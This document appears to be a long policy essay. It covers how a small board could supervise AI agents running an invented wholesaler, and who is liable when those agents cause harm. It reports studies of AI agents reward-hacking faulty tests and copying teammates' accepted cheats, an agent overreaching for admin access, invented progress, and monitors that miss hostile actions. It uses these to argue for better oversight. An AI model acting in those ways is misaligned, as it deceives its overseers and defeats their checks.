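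Having the agents explain their work more clearly may not be enough for people to catch their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only half of the people affected noticed.

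The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In the second of the three studies, several people had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A director who reads a neat account of how an agent chose a glove may make the same mistake, so the flag should link to the data sheet itself.

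The largest experiment was run by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent it tested. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the agent, which asked them to approve commands as it worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

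The two kinds of check also tended to fail together. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the success rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results probably understate what a careful director could do. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not hurt them, and the dangerous request arrived without warning among many routine ones. The directors would be reading a list in which one flag in 12 is a real problem, and they could lose money or their reputations. But each director would have to review about 73 flags a week, well past the point at which the testers had almost stopped noticing dangerous requests.

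### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two errors that come from relying too much on automation. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or they may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The invented company's directors could make both errors, by approving an action that was rightly flagged and by assuming that the thousands of unflagged actions are safe.

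Expertise gives only partial protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The error rate was high and the AI was simulated, so these figures do not carry over to a clinic, let alone to a wholesaler. But the experiment shows that people who can do a job well alone may do it badly when an AI suggests a wrong answer.

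People may also fail to notice that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with an AI's help. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly.

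Half of the physicians had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, a common remedy for automation bias. In the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Their first diagnoses were no less accurate than at the start, but they had changed correct answers to wrong ones. The invented company's directors should still write down their views before they talk to one another, but this may not protect them from a faulty agent.

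A simple count would have revealed what most of the physicians missed. The directors could keep a weekly tally of returned goods, corrected invoices and complaints for each group of agents, and look into any group whose numbers double. That way, they would not have to rely on a general impression that things are going well.

There is less evidence on loss of skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who supervise a system for long enough may lose the knowledge they need to judge its output. One of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said her coding skills were getting rusty. Neither source measures how fast this happens. A director who used to buy laboratory supplies could guard against it with little effort by placing a few orders a month without the agents' help.

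### Watching for something rare

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* explains that vigilance, which means keeping one's attention on a task in which little happens, tends to decline over time. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for missing rare targets on 102 students who had to spot a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and measure how well each one performs.

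About 8% of the invented company's flags are real, which is close to the 10% in this experiment. An outside firm could plant 20 bad orders a week among the flags, such as a glove with the wrong rating or an invoice for goods that never arrived. The directors would then have 238 items to check, which would take 23.8 hours, practically all their time, so they would have to reduce the false alarms first. In return, they would learn their real success rate instead of assuming it is 70%.

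The planted cases must resemble the real ones. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the students looked for two letters and improved mainly on the one the researchers had planted more often. A board that practised on bad invoices could become very good at spotting them without getting any better at spotting unsafe gloves.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. It also argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets the vendor and the agency blame the person overseeing the system when it goes wrong.

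Green's argument about governments also fits the invented company well, although a university can change glove suppliers more easily than citizens can escape a government's decisions. A customer who hears that "a human board supervises our agents" may assume that somebody has checked the gloves. If nobody has, the three directors have made the company seem safer than it is. The AI provider could also blame the directors when a student gets hurt, even though they never had time to see the order.

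The newer studies support Green's main premise, but human reviewers can still be useful. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment was wrong every time, the physicians were still right 58% of the time. Even weak review is worth having as long as nobody overestimates how many errors it catches.

Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The invented company could apply this test to each type of work. If the directors caught only 30% of planted faults in orders for solvents, they should not rely on their own checks when the agents buy solvents. They could use a laboratory test or a human buyer instead. The same criticism applies to laws that require human oversight.

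### Why one bad action leads to another

Many people propose having agents check other agents to make up for the shortage of human time. As with directors' votes, a second check adds much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time, so at the invented company one harmful action gets through about every five weeks. If they always make the same errors, two get through every week, the same as with one monitor.

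Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and not to write code just to satisfy a test. Agents that wrote such code anyway were cheating.

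In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work and whether it had been accepted or rejected. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same model and the same rule.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. This cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

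Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Something similar could happen at a wholesaler. Suppose a buying agent ticks a box to confirm that it has read a product's data sheet when it hasn't opened it, and the ordering software accepts the purchase. Other agents that consult the order history could learn that this works. The harmful actions would then come in bursts, with perhaps none for nine weeks and 200 in the tenth, instead of being spread evenly through the year.

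A burst is easier to find because a random sample of 240 would have a 91% chance of including at least one of the 200. A director who found one could then search the log for the rest. A burst is also much more dangerous, since a whole week's purchases may share the same fault before anyone looks.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a board should test the model it uses. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes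 unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though the agents may have been misbehaving already and the strength of the effect is unclear.

The habit did not always last. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time, not much more than the 32% among agents with no such history. The invented company could therefore start its agents afresh each day and keep rejected orders out of the history they read, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected work stops the spread. The company should also mark an order as successful only after something other than the ordering agent has checked it. It should get its monitor from a different developer, which makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

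### Five ways to supervise

A board can combine several methods. The table compares them for the invented company, assuming each check takes six minutes of a director's time, which costs $10.

| Method | What it catches best | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Serious harm that nobody could undo | $10 an action, and a delay for the customer | Faults the approver doesn't recognise, and everything that needs no approval |
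| Review afterwards | Faults that happen often | $1,000 a week for a sample of 100 | Rare faults, and harm that has already happened |
| Exception reports | Known warning signs, such as complaints or sudden price rises | An hour or two a week | Anything that nobody thought to put on the list |
| Outside audit | False records, and problems the directors have stopped noticing | A fee, plus a few hours each quarter | Most of what happens between audits |
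| AI monitor | Most harmful actions of a familiar kind, at any hour | Running costs, plus $2,180 a week to check 218 flags | Errors it shares with the agents |

Approval is the only one of these methods that lets a person stop a bad order before the company pays for it, but it quickly becomes less effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

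Approving plans may work better than approving single actions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections must be a matter of taste rather than safety, but people evidently read the plans. Each Monday, the invented company's agents could send the directors a list of the new suppliers and products the agents plan to try that week, which would be far easier to think about than 30 separate requests.

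Giving people more to check can make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. Suppose the invented company's monitor ranks its 218 flags, and the top 100 contain 14 of the 18 real problems. If the directors check only those 100 and recognise 70% of the problems, they stop about ten. If they check all 218 and fatigue lowers that to 40%, they stop about seven.

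Reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards is a good way to find common faults, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. If an agent gets the delivery address wrong in 2% of its actions, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error. Random checks also cover actions that the monitor did not flag, so they can expose a type of error that it always misses.

Exception reports take little work because a person writes the rules once and ordinary software applies them. They would catch an agent that paid twice for the same delivery, but if the rules covered only price and quantity, they would miss the original glove order, because both were ordinary.

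An outside auditor can compare the log with bank statements, delivery notes and what customers say they received. This is the best protection against invented progress, which can look consistent within the log. An audit comes too late to help the student with the burned hand, but it might prevent another injury.

AI monitors are the only method that can cover all 20,000 actions, and they can block an action as well as report it. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check stopped it. In a separate test by the safety firm Apollo Research, the improved check missed 7% of deliberately hostile actions. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, the figure a board would most need to plan its week. Anthropic still recommends that people review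 high-stakes changes to live systems.

The directors may not notice when they have taken on too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "oversight saturation" and says it can happen long before anything visibly fails. The directors should therefore decide in advance how many hours to spend checking flags. In 12 hours a week, they can check 120 flags. To stay within that limit, the company must either cut the monitor's false-alarm rate to about 0.5% or limit its agents to about 11,000 actions a week. Slowing the agents down would be odd for an AI-run company, but it would be more honest than claiming to supervise 20,000 actions a week when the directors cannot check all the flags.

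### Don't all boards see only a fraction?

Boards of large companies also see almost nothing of what their companies do. Boeing's directors did not watch anyone refit a door plug, and a supermarket's directors do not read its invoices. If that is acceptable with human staff, why should three directors worry about checking only 1.2% of an AI's actions?

The comparison is right about what a board is for. Directors set limits, choose who does the work, ask for reports and react to bad news, none of which requires checking every transaction. Fagan suggests that as automation spreads, managers will become more like trustees, who mainly protect property, than like people who make business decisions. Three directors could do that job in 24 hours a week if the reports were reliable.

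In a company with human staff, much of the supervision happens between the board and the work. A manager oversees the buyer, warehouse staff check what arrives, and the accounts department queries odd invoices. Three full-time managers at a human-staffed wholesaler would supply 120 hours of supervision a week before anything reached the board. That is five times the total at the hypothetical AI-run company of the same size, where the board has to do the managers' job as well as its own.

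Employees also make different mistakes from one another. If one buyer misreads a data sheet, another may well read it correctly, but a fault in a shared model can affect every order from the moment the company installs the model. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because people also copy one another's bad behaviour. Vaid based the predictions about agents on research into human groups, which found that people break rules more readily when they see others do so and get away with it. Employees, however, can go home, talk to their families and decide to report what they have seen.

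The invented company could fill in some of the missing layer by hiring an experienced laboratory buyer as a contractor at $40 an hour. The buyer could check all 218 flags for about $45,000 a year and pass only the difficult ones to the directors. That is a little over a third of what the three directors cost at $100 an hour. A fourth person would then have a regular part in running the business.

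## Who pays when an agent's contract or action causes loss

The company usually pays. It normally has to honour the contracts its AI agents make, and it is the first to be sued when their choices injure someone. But a large claim can exceed everything the company has. If a court ordered the invented company to pay $5 million, $2 million of its debts would go unpaid, rising to $3 million if its insurance policy excluded AI.

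### Contracts that no human has read

An agent's purchase of gloves at $9 a box is not invalid in Delaware just because no director read the emails in which the agent agreed to the price. The Delaware Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review, which is not the same as a legal agent. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or saw its terms, and a program can also form one with a person. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their behaviour, for example if the supplier negotiated by email.

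The Act, which took effect in 2000, leaves open when an agent's act counts as the company's own, and the company owes the price only if it does. The federal equivalent, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code, likewise protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Attribution is easy to show for the gloves, because the company gave the agent an email account, a budget and the job of buying laboratory supplies. It would be harder to show if a hacker had taken over the account.

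In doubtful cases, lawyers borrow from agency law. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the company gave the agent, from apparent authority, which the company led an outsider to believe the agent had. For an AI agent, the evidence would include its permissions and instructions, and how the company presented it to customers. A company can also approve a deal afterwards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a business may have to treat an unauthorised act as authorised if it knowingly accepts the benefits.

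English lawyers can reach the same result more directly. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* describes an AI system as an instrument and argues that whoever uses it must accept the terms the system agrees to. The uncertainty that Anthropic described to investors therefore probably matters more for unusual deals than for routine ones.

### What the Air Canada ruling decided

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was narrower than people suggest when they cite it as proof that a company must keep its chatbot's promises, as they often do. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page of the website correctly stated that customers could not claim after travel.

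The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given out false information and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

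A contract entitles a customer to what the company promised, whereas damages for misrepresentation only put her back where she would have been without the false information. If she had not yet spent anything, she would have little to claim for misrepresentation. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might also have a defence to that claim, though Air Canada offered no evidence of such testing.

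### When two programs agree an absurd price

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 the exchange's operator, Quoine, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had given its own software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange had few or no orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's software sold ether at the fallback price to two other traders, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

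Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. The majority held that the programs had made valid contracts, although nobody knew about them beforehand. To decide whether a mistake could undo the trades, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the code and each trade. It would have mattered if he had realised, or should have realised, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and had set out to exploit this. But he had chosen the fallback to keep the software running. In addition, the other traders' mistake was about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms.

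One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court undo a deal if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to AI agents. Both programs in the case were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so a court could examine the programmer's reasons for a price. An AI agent may answer the same email differently on different days, and nobody chooses its prices in advance. A court could ask what the people who wrote its instructions knew, but they would often have known nothing about the deal. Mance's test seems to fit better because a court can apply it to the price itself.

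Quoine had also published a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of its contract with users. A wholesaler that wants to be able to cancel orders made at obviously wrong prices should therefore include that right in the terms its customers accept.

### Selling gloves at a tenth of the price

The invented company charged the university $11 a box for 400 boxes of gloves, or $4,400. If an agent misplaced a decimal point and agreed to $1.10 a box, the university would owe $440. The company would still owe its supplier $3,600, so it would lose $3,160 on the order.

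The company could argue that the agent had no authority, because the board limited discounts to 10%. This argument is weak if the university never heard of the limit. The company put the agent in charge of sales, so a customer could reasonably believe it had the power to agree a price. The argument would be much stronger if the company's standard terms required a director to approve larger discounts.

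Mistake is probably the better argument. US courts often let a company escape a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic matter such as price and the other side knew or had reason to know. A university buyer who paid $11 last month has good reason to suspect an error at $1.10, while a new customer who thought she had found a clearance sale has less. A 20% discount would probably stand, because ordinary sellers often offer discounts like that.

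The university could respond that a company that lets software set prices unchecked accepts the risk of such errors. It is unclear how US courts will treat this argument. It is most persuasive against a company that knew its agent was misquoting prices and left it running. A customer who had tricked the agent into offering the price would struggle to make the same argument.

If the university also used an AI agent to buy the gloves, perhaps no human on either side noticed the price. A court that followed the majority in Quoine would look for someone at the university who had meant to exploit such errors, and would probably uphold the sale if it found nobody. Under Mance's test, the company could probably cancel the sale.

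The company should act as soon as it discovers the error. If a director notices the price and ships the gloves anyway, the director has probably approved the deal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained the mistake. Most small disputes will probably end similarly, since a lawsuit would cost far more than $3,160.

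Under Delaware law, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 4,000 boxes instead of 400, can undo the order if she had no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. A confirmation page would prevent many of these disputes. The rule does not help a company whose own agent made the error.

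### Harm to someone outside the contract

The student who burned her hand never bought anything from the company, so she would probably sue it for negligence. She would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a company has a poor defence if it says nobody could have predicted the agent's choice, because it need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company should expect its agents to surprise it. Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Suppose one new glove supplier in 500 sends an unsuitable product, and each case leads to claims of $600,000. The expected harm is $1,200 an order, so a company that refused to pay $300 for a laboratory test would look careless.

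Employers face a stricter rule. If a human buyer carelessly misread the data sheet, her employer would normally have to pay for the injury even if it had trained and supervised her well. Baker McKenzie thinks the general principles behind this rule point towards holding companies responsible for their AI agents too. But the rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it makes one person answer for another person's wrong, and software is not a person who can commit one.

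The difference matters when a board has been careful. If the directors had tested the agent and set sensible limits, but it still misread the words "ten minutes", the student might lose a negligence claim that she would have won if a human buyer had made the same mistake. A business could then reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, which is a good reason for courts to extend the employer's rule to AI agents. A court could also follow the Air Canada tribunal and treat the agent's output as the company's own, but it would still have to decide how careful an AI agent should be.

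Many US states also make the seller of a defective product pay for injuries even if the seller was not careless. Delaware does not apply that rule to ordinary sales of goods, but a student injured elsewhere might be able to use her own state's law.

An AI agent can also do harm by using a website without permission. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent made purchases on Amazon for its users. The court found that the agent may have broken federal hacking law even though the users had authorised it, according to FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*. The blogger Goryachev reports that an appeals court cancelled the injunction on August 4 and sent the case back. The appeal left open whether users of such an agent might be liable, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Until a court settles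 this, the invented company's agents should not collect quotes from supplier websites that forbid automated visitors.

### Claims against the developer or supplier

The company might try to recover its losses from the firm that supplied its agents, but the contract will probably limit what it can claim. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found a standard cap of 12 months' fees. Under that cap, if the invented company paid $4,000 a month, it could recover at most $48,000, less than 1% of a $5 million claim.

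That cap would not normally bind the student, because she never signed the contract. She would still have to show that the developer or supplier did something wrong and that this caused her burn. The developer would argue that it made a general-purpose model and that the company chose to let the model buy safety equipment.

Blycha and colleagues point to two cases that could make such claims easier. In 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a firm supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's legal agent. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The second case may help show how much care a developer must take, but it is at a very early stage.

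Europe's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective AI system even if the developer was not careless. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release, which makes it harder for a developer to blame an injury on something the system learned later.

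The directive compensates individuals for injury and some kinds of property damage, so it would not help a company that sold its gloves too cheaply. A burned student in Germany could more easily claim against the maker of the gloves than against the maker of the software that chose them. An EU wholesaler may also have to pay, as a distributor, if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and the wholesaler cannot name its own supplier within a month of being asked. An agent that buys from unfamiliar suppliers should therefore record who they are.

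In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have given them easier access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a company used an AI agent carelessly therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

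### A $5 million claim

Suppose the unsuitable gloves injure many students and a court orders the invented company to pay them $5 million. The company already owed $0.5 million, so it now owes $5.5 million. The table assumes that no lender has a prior claim on its assets, so its creditors share them in proportion to what each is owed.

| | The insurer pays $1 million | The policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
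| Money available, including insurance | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total debts | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Debts left unpaid | $2 million | $3 million |
| Amount the students collect | About $3.2 million | About $2.3 million |

The insurance goes to the students, while other creditors, such as suppliers, share only the company's assets. Even these figures are optimistic, because a bankrupt wholesaler rarely gets full value for its stock, and lawyers and administrators take their fees first.

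### How far have AI exclusions spread?

RSE Magazine reported that 2,369 exclusions for generative AI were in force across 49 US states in mid-2026. This figure counts records in insurers' filings with state regulators, not companies that had lost their cover. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, traces it to Trades Coverage, a business that sells insurance. Trades Coverage searched filings up to July 31 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force.

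These records cover filings, which let an insurer use an exclusion once they are in force but do not show whether it has added the exclusion to any policy. The insurer AIG, for example, had filed exclusions but told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

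The filings still show that the industry is preparing to withdraw cover. Their number rose from zero in mid-2025, after the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published its exclusion forms. About 97% of the records concern types of insurance that small businesses and contractors commonly buy.

The invented company's cover for the burned students may depend on which exclusion form its policy uses. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage in the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. Either form could remove cover for the students. CG 40 48 would not, because it excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as a false statement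 about a competitor.

An insurer would argue that the injuries arose from generative AI because an AI agent chose the gloves. The company could reply that a bad glove burned the students, and that a human buyer might have chosen it too. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI, which creates content, from AI that processes data and makes decisions. The company could also argue that its agent was making a decision when it chose the gloves, not creating content, but this argument is weak if the same language model wrote the emails and picked the supplier. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that only partly concerns AI, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*.

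Other exclusions are broader. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. It would also bar claims over statements about a company's AI plans and over demands to investigate AI risks, as National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* shows. At every renewal, the three directors should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that both the company's policy and their own cover decisions made by AI agents.

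### Who else can the students reach?

The shareholders are the obvious target, since they own the company and may have taken profits from it. To make them pay, the students would have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil, which Delaware courts rarely do. The courts consider whether the company had enough money for its business, kept proper records and stayed separate from its owners, and whether the owners drained its funds. They also look for fraud or a similar injustice, and the company's inability to pay its debts is not enough by itself.

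The invented company would probably pass this test. It started the year with $2 million in net assets, bought insurance and has a board that meets. Using AI agents should not change the result, because the test concerns how an owner treats the company rather than who does its daily work. A founder would be at greater risk if she gave the agents instructions without telling the board, or paid her own bills from the company's account. If she had taken $1.8 million out of the company after learning about the injuries, creditors could also ask a court to recover the payment.

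A director is personally liable to the students only for a wrong she took part in. This liability is separate from her duties to the company. If she read that the gloves resisted acid for only ten minutes and approved them for an hour-long experiment, the students could argue that her own carelessness injured them. The other two directors would have a much better defence if they never saw the order.

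This gives directors an incentive to leave product approvals to an agent, because they are more likely to be held personally liable for a dangerous product if they approved it themselves. The company should still keep directors involved in safety decisions, and should make sure that their insurance covers claims for bodily injury, which many directors' policies exclude.

The developer may have far more money than the shareholders or directors, but the students would have the most trouble proving a claim against it. Much of the $2 million would probably remain unpaid.

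### Ways to cover the shortfall

A legislature could make companies strictly liable for harm their AI agents cause, so the students would not have to prove carelessness. This would also stop a company from benefiting when nobody can explain its agent's choice. Blycha and colleagues call this an open legal question and warn that companies might stop using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk. Strict liability also would not help the invented company's victims collect more than the $2.5 million it has. Making the developer strictly liable would give victims access to more money, but the company might then have less reason to check what its agents buy.

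A minimum capital rule, like the one proposed for AICs, would make more money available to pay claims. It would also strengthen the threat of damages, which Arbel and colleagues rely on to keep AI-run companies careful. But holding capital against a rare, large loss is expensive. Even if its insurer paid, the invented company would need another $2 million to cover the $5 million claim in full. If that money could earn 8% elsewhere, setting it aside would cost $160,000 a year. With a 1% chance of such a claim each year, the expected shortfall is only $20,000 a year.

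Insurance is cheaper in principle because many companies share the risk. An insurer could charge $40,000 a year, twice the expected loss, for the extra $2 million of cover, and the company would still save $120,000. Insurers can also demand safeguards before they offer cover. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government.

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Trades Coverage found no state-approved insurer offering contractors a standalone policy to replace the excluded AI cover. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Mosaic, which covers some AI-enhanced software, has declined to insure risks from large language models, calling their outputs "a black box".

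Insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that affected many of a model's users. If the law required AI-run companies to buy insurance that nobody sells, it would in effect ban them. A government could avoid this by covering losses above a certain level, though taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

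A guarantee from a parent company or founder requires neither a new law nor a willing insurer. It costs little unless something goes wrong, and it gives the guarantor a strong reason to watch the agents. But it gives up some of the limited liability that attracts investors, and the guarantor can pay no more than they own when the claim arrives. The invented company has no parent, so its founder would have to promise her own money. A $2 million guarantee would cover the rest of the $5 million claim if the insurer also paid, but would leave $1 million unpaid if the policy excluded AI.

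## Answering to regulators and criminal courts

Insurance and guarantees can pay for harm, but regulators usually also want a named human to sign a document and take responsibility for it. The three directors can honestly do this for a small wholesaler, but not for a bank or a listed company. Criminal law is harder to apply because a court normally convicts a company based on what its people did and intended. If only AI agents committed a crime, there may be nobody to convict.

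### Where the law requires a named person

The table lists eight common requirements and whether a director who works 8 hours a week could meet them.

| Requirement | Who must act | What that person must do | Could a part-time director do it? | Does it apply to the invented company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal tax return | An officer | Examine the return and believe it is true | Yes, with an accountant's help | Yes |
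| Delaware annual report | An officer or director | Give the directors' correct names and addresses | Yes, in a few minutes | Yes |
| UK annual accounts | The board, with one director signing | Take reasonable steps to make sure the accounts follow the rules | Yes, if she checks them against bank records | No |
| US listed company's reports | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Review every report and test the company's financial controls each quarter | No | No |
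| UK ownership register | The company and its main owners | Identify anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes | Yes | No |
| Shipping hazardous goods in the US | Someone acting for the shipper | Confirm that the goods are correctly classified, packed and labelled | Only if she sees the packing | Only if it ships the goods itself |
| Licensed work, such as dispensing medicines | The licence holder | Use her own professional judgement | Only if she has the licence and does the work | No |
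| Senior role at a UK financial firm | A person the regulator has approved | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area | Very unlikely | No |

The tax return matters most to the invented company. The officer who signs it declares, under penalty of perjury, that she has examined the return and believes it is true, correct and complete. An honest mistake is not a crime, but signing a return she does not believe is a felony with a maximum sentence of three years. The agents can prepare every figure, but if she signs without opening the file, her statement that she examined it is false even if the figures are right. The director who knows finance could spend two full days a year comparing the agents' accounts with the bank statements, which would take two weeks of her usual hours.

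In the UK, directors who approve unlawful accounts commit an offence if they knew about the problem or were reckless about it, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A director who knows that AI agents sometimes report work they never did, but approves their accounts without checking them, risks committing this offence.

Listed companies face much tougher rules. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if she acted wilfully. At a company that takes 20,000 actions a week, testing the controls on those actions every quarter is a full-time job for several people.

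Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or investment firm has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can discipline her unless she took the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. If AI agents approved a bank's loans, the manager responsible for lending would have to explain how she had controlled them.

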